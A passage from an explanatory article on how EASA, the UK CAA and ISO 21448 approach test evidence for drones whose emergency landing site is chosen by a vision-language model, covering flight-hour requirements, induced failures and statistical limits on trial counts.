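EASA considers this kind of testing infeasible from SAIL IV upwards. For SAIL VI, it has proposed a limit of one in 100 million for catastrophic failures. Some commenters called this limit overly conservative. If the limit is per flight hour, demonstrating it by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure.

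The definition of "loss of control" includes any situation "whose outcome heavily relies on providence", not only crashes. The simulated drone that landed on a highway because the traffic happened to clear would arguably count, even though it touched down intact.

Flight hours, however, are a poor measure of how much an emergency landing system has been tested, because the system is idle for most of them. With one emergency per 1,000 hours, a 3,000-hour campaign would test it about three times. The UK CAA guidance therefore calls for deliberately induced failures when ordinary flights don't sufficiently test a system that operates only in an emergency. EASA's 2025 guidance leaves credit for such tests to be decided case by case while authorities work out the details.

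EASA also wants the hours spread over several aircraft. Its *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) refers to an industry standard for the number, and EASA told a manufacturer that the minimum is three. Using several aircraft helps reveal a badly made motor or a loose connector, but it does little for a VLM, because three drones running the same model will make the same mistakes. The UK guidance warns that test hours do not allow an accurate analysis of some software and calls for other methods in those cases, such as systematic checks of the code's decisions. Those methods suit ordinary programs better than a model with billions of learned parameters, so it isn't obvious what a manufacturer could submit instead for a VLM.

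Both authorities recognise that test results can become invalid. If a loss of control leads to a design change, the UK guidance requires an analysis of whether the earlier test hours still count, and the manufacturer may have to repeat the whole test campaign. Replacing the VLM should require the same analysis.

Operators can also use their own record to move up a level. In EASA's example, a company that flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre completes 3,000 hours without losing control, and may then fly over areas with up to 5,000. It must show that the denser areas bring no new hazards, or that it has dealt with any they do bring. This condition would be hard to meet for a landing system, because denser areas have more roofs and busy roads and fewer open fields.

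### AI guidance and vehicle standards

The SORA hours apply to the drone as a whole. EASA is developing separate rules for AI, which were still proposals in 2026. In November 2025, it published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

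EASA's technical guidance from 2024 covers AI that assists people or acts under their oversight. A drone that chooses its own landing site with nobody able to intervene would probably fall under "advanced automation", the agency's highest level. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to that level in a draft that was open for comment until 12 August.

In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions for authorities to ask about an AI system. The questions cover much of the test plan above: what the system's operating limits are, what it should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment. The paper sets no minimum number of trials or maximum false acceptance rate. EASA wants evidence in proportion to the risk, so an applicant has to justify its own numbers. EASA's research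 report *MLEAP final deliverable* compares methods for checking that a dataset represents the intended conditions and includes unusual cases.

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the system misjudges a situation, as a VLM does when it judges a pond to be a safe surface. The standard requires developers to test known dangerous scenarios and to argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Developers can stage hazards to gather evidence about the known scenarios. For evidence about the unknown ones, they need to test in many varied places that they did not choose for their hazards. By the rule of three, if 3,000 independent trials reveal no new kind of dangerous failure, such failures could still occur as often as about once in 1,000 trials.
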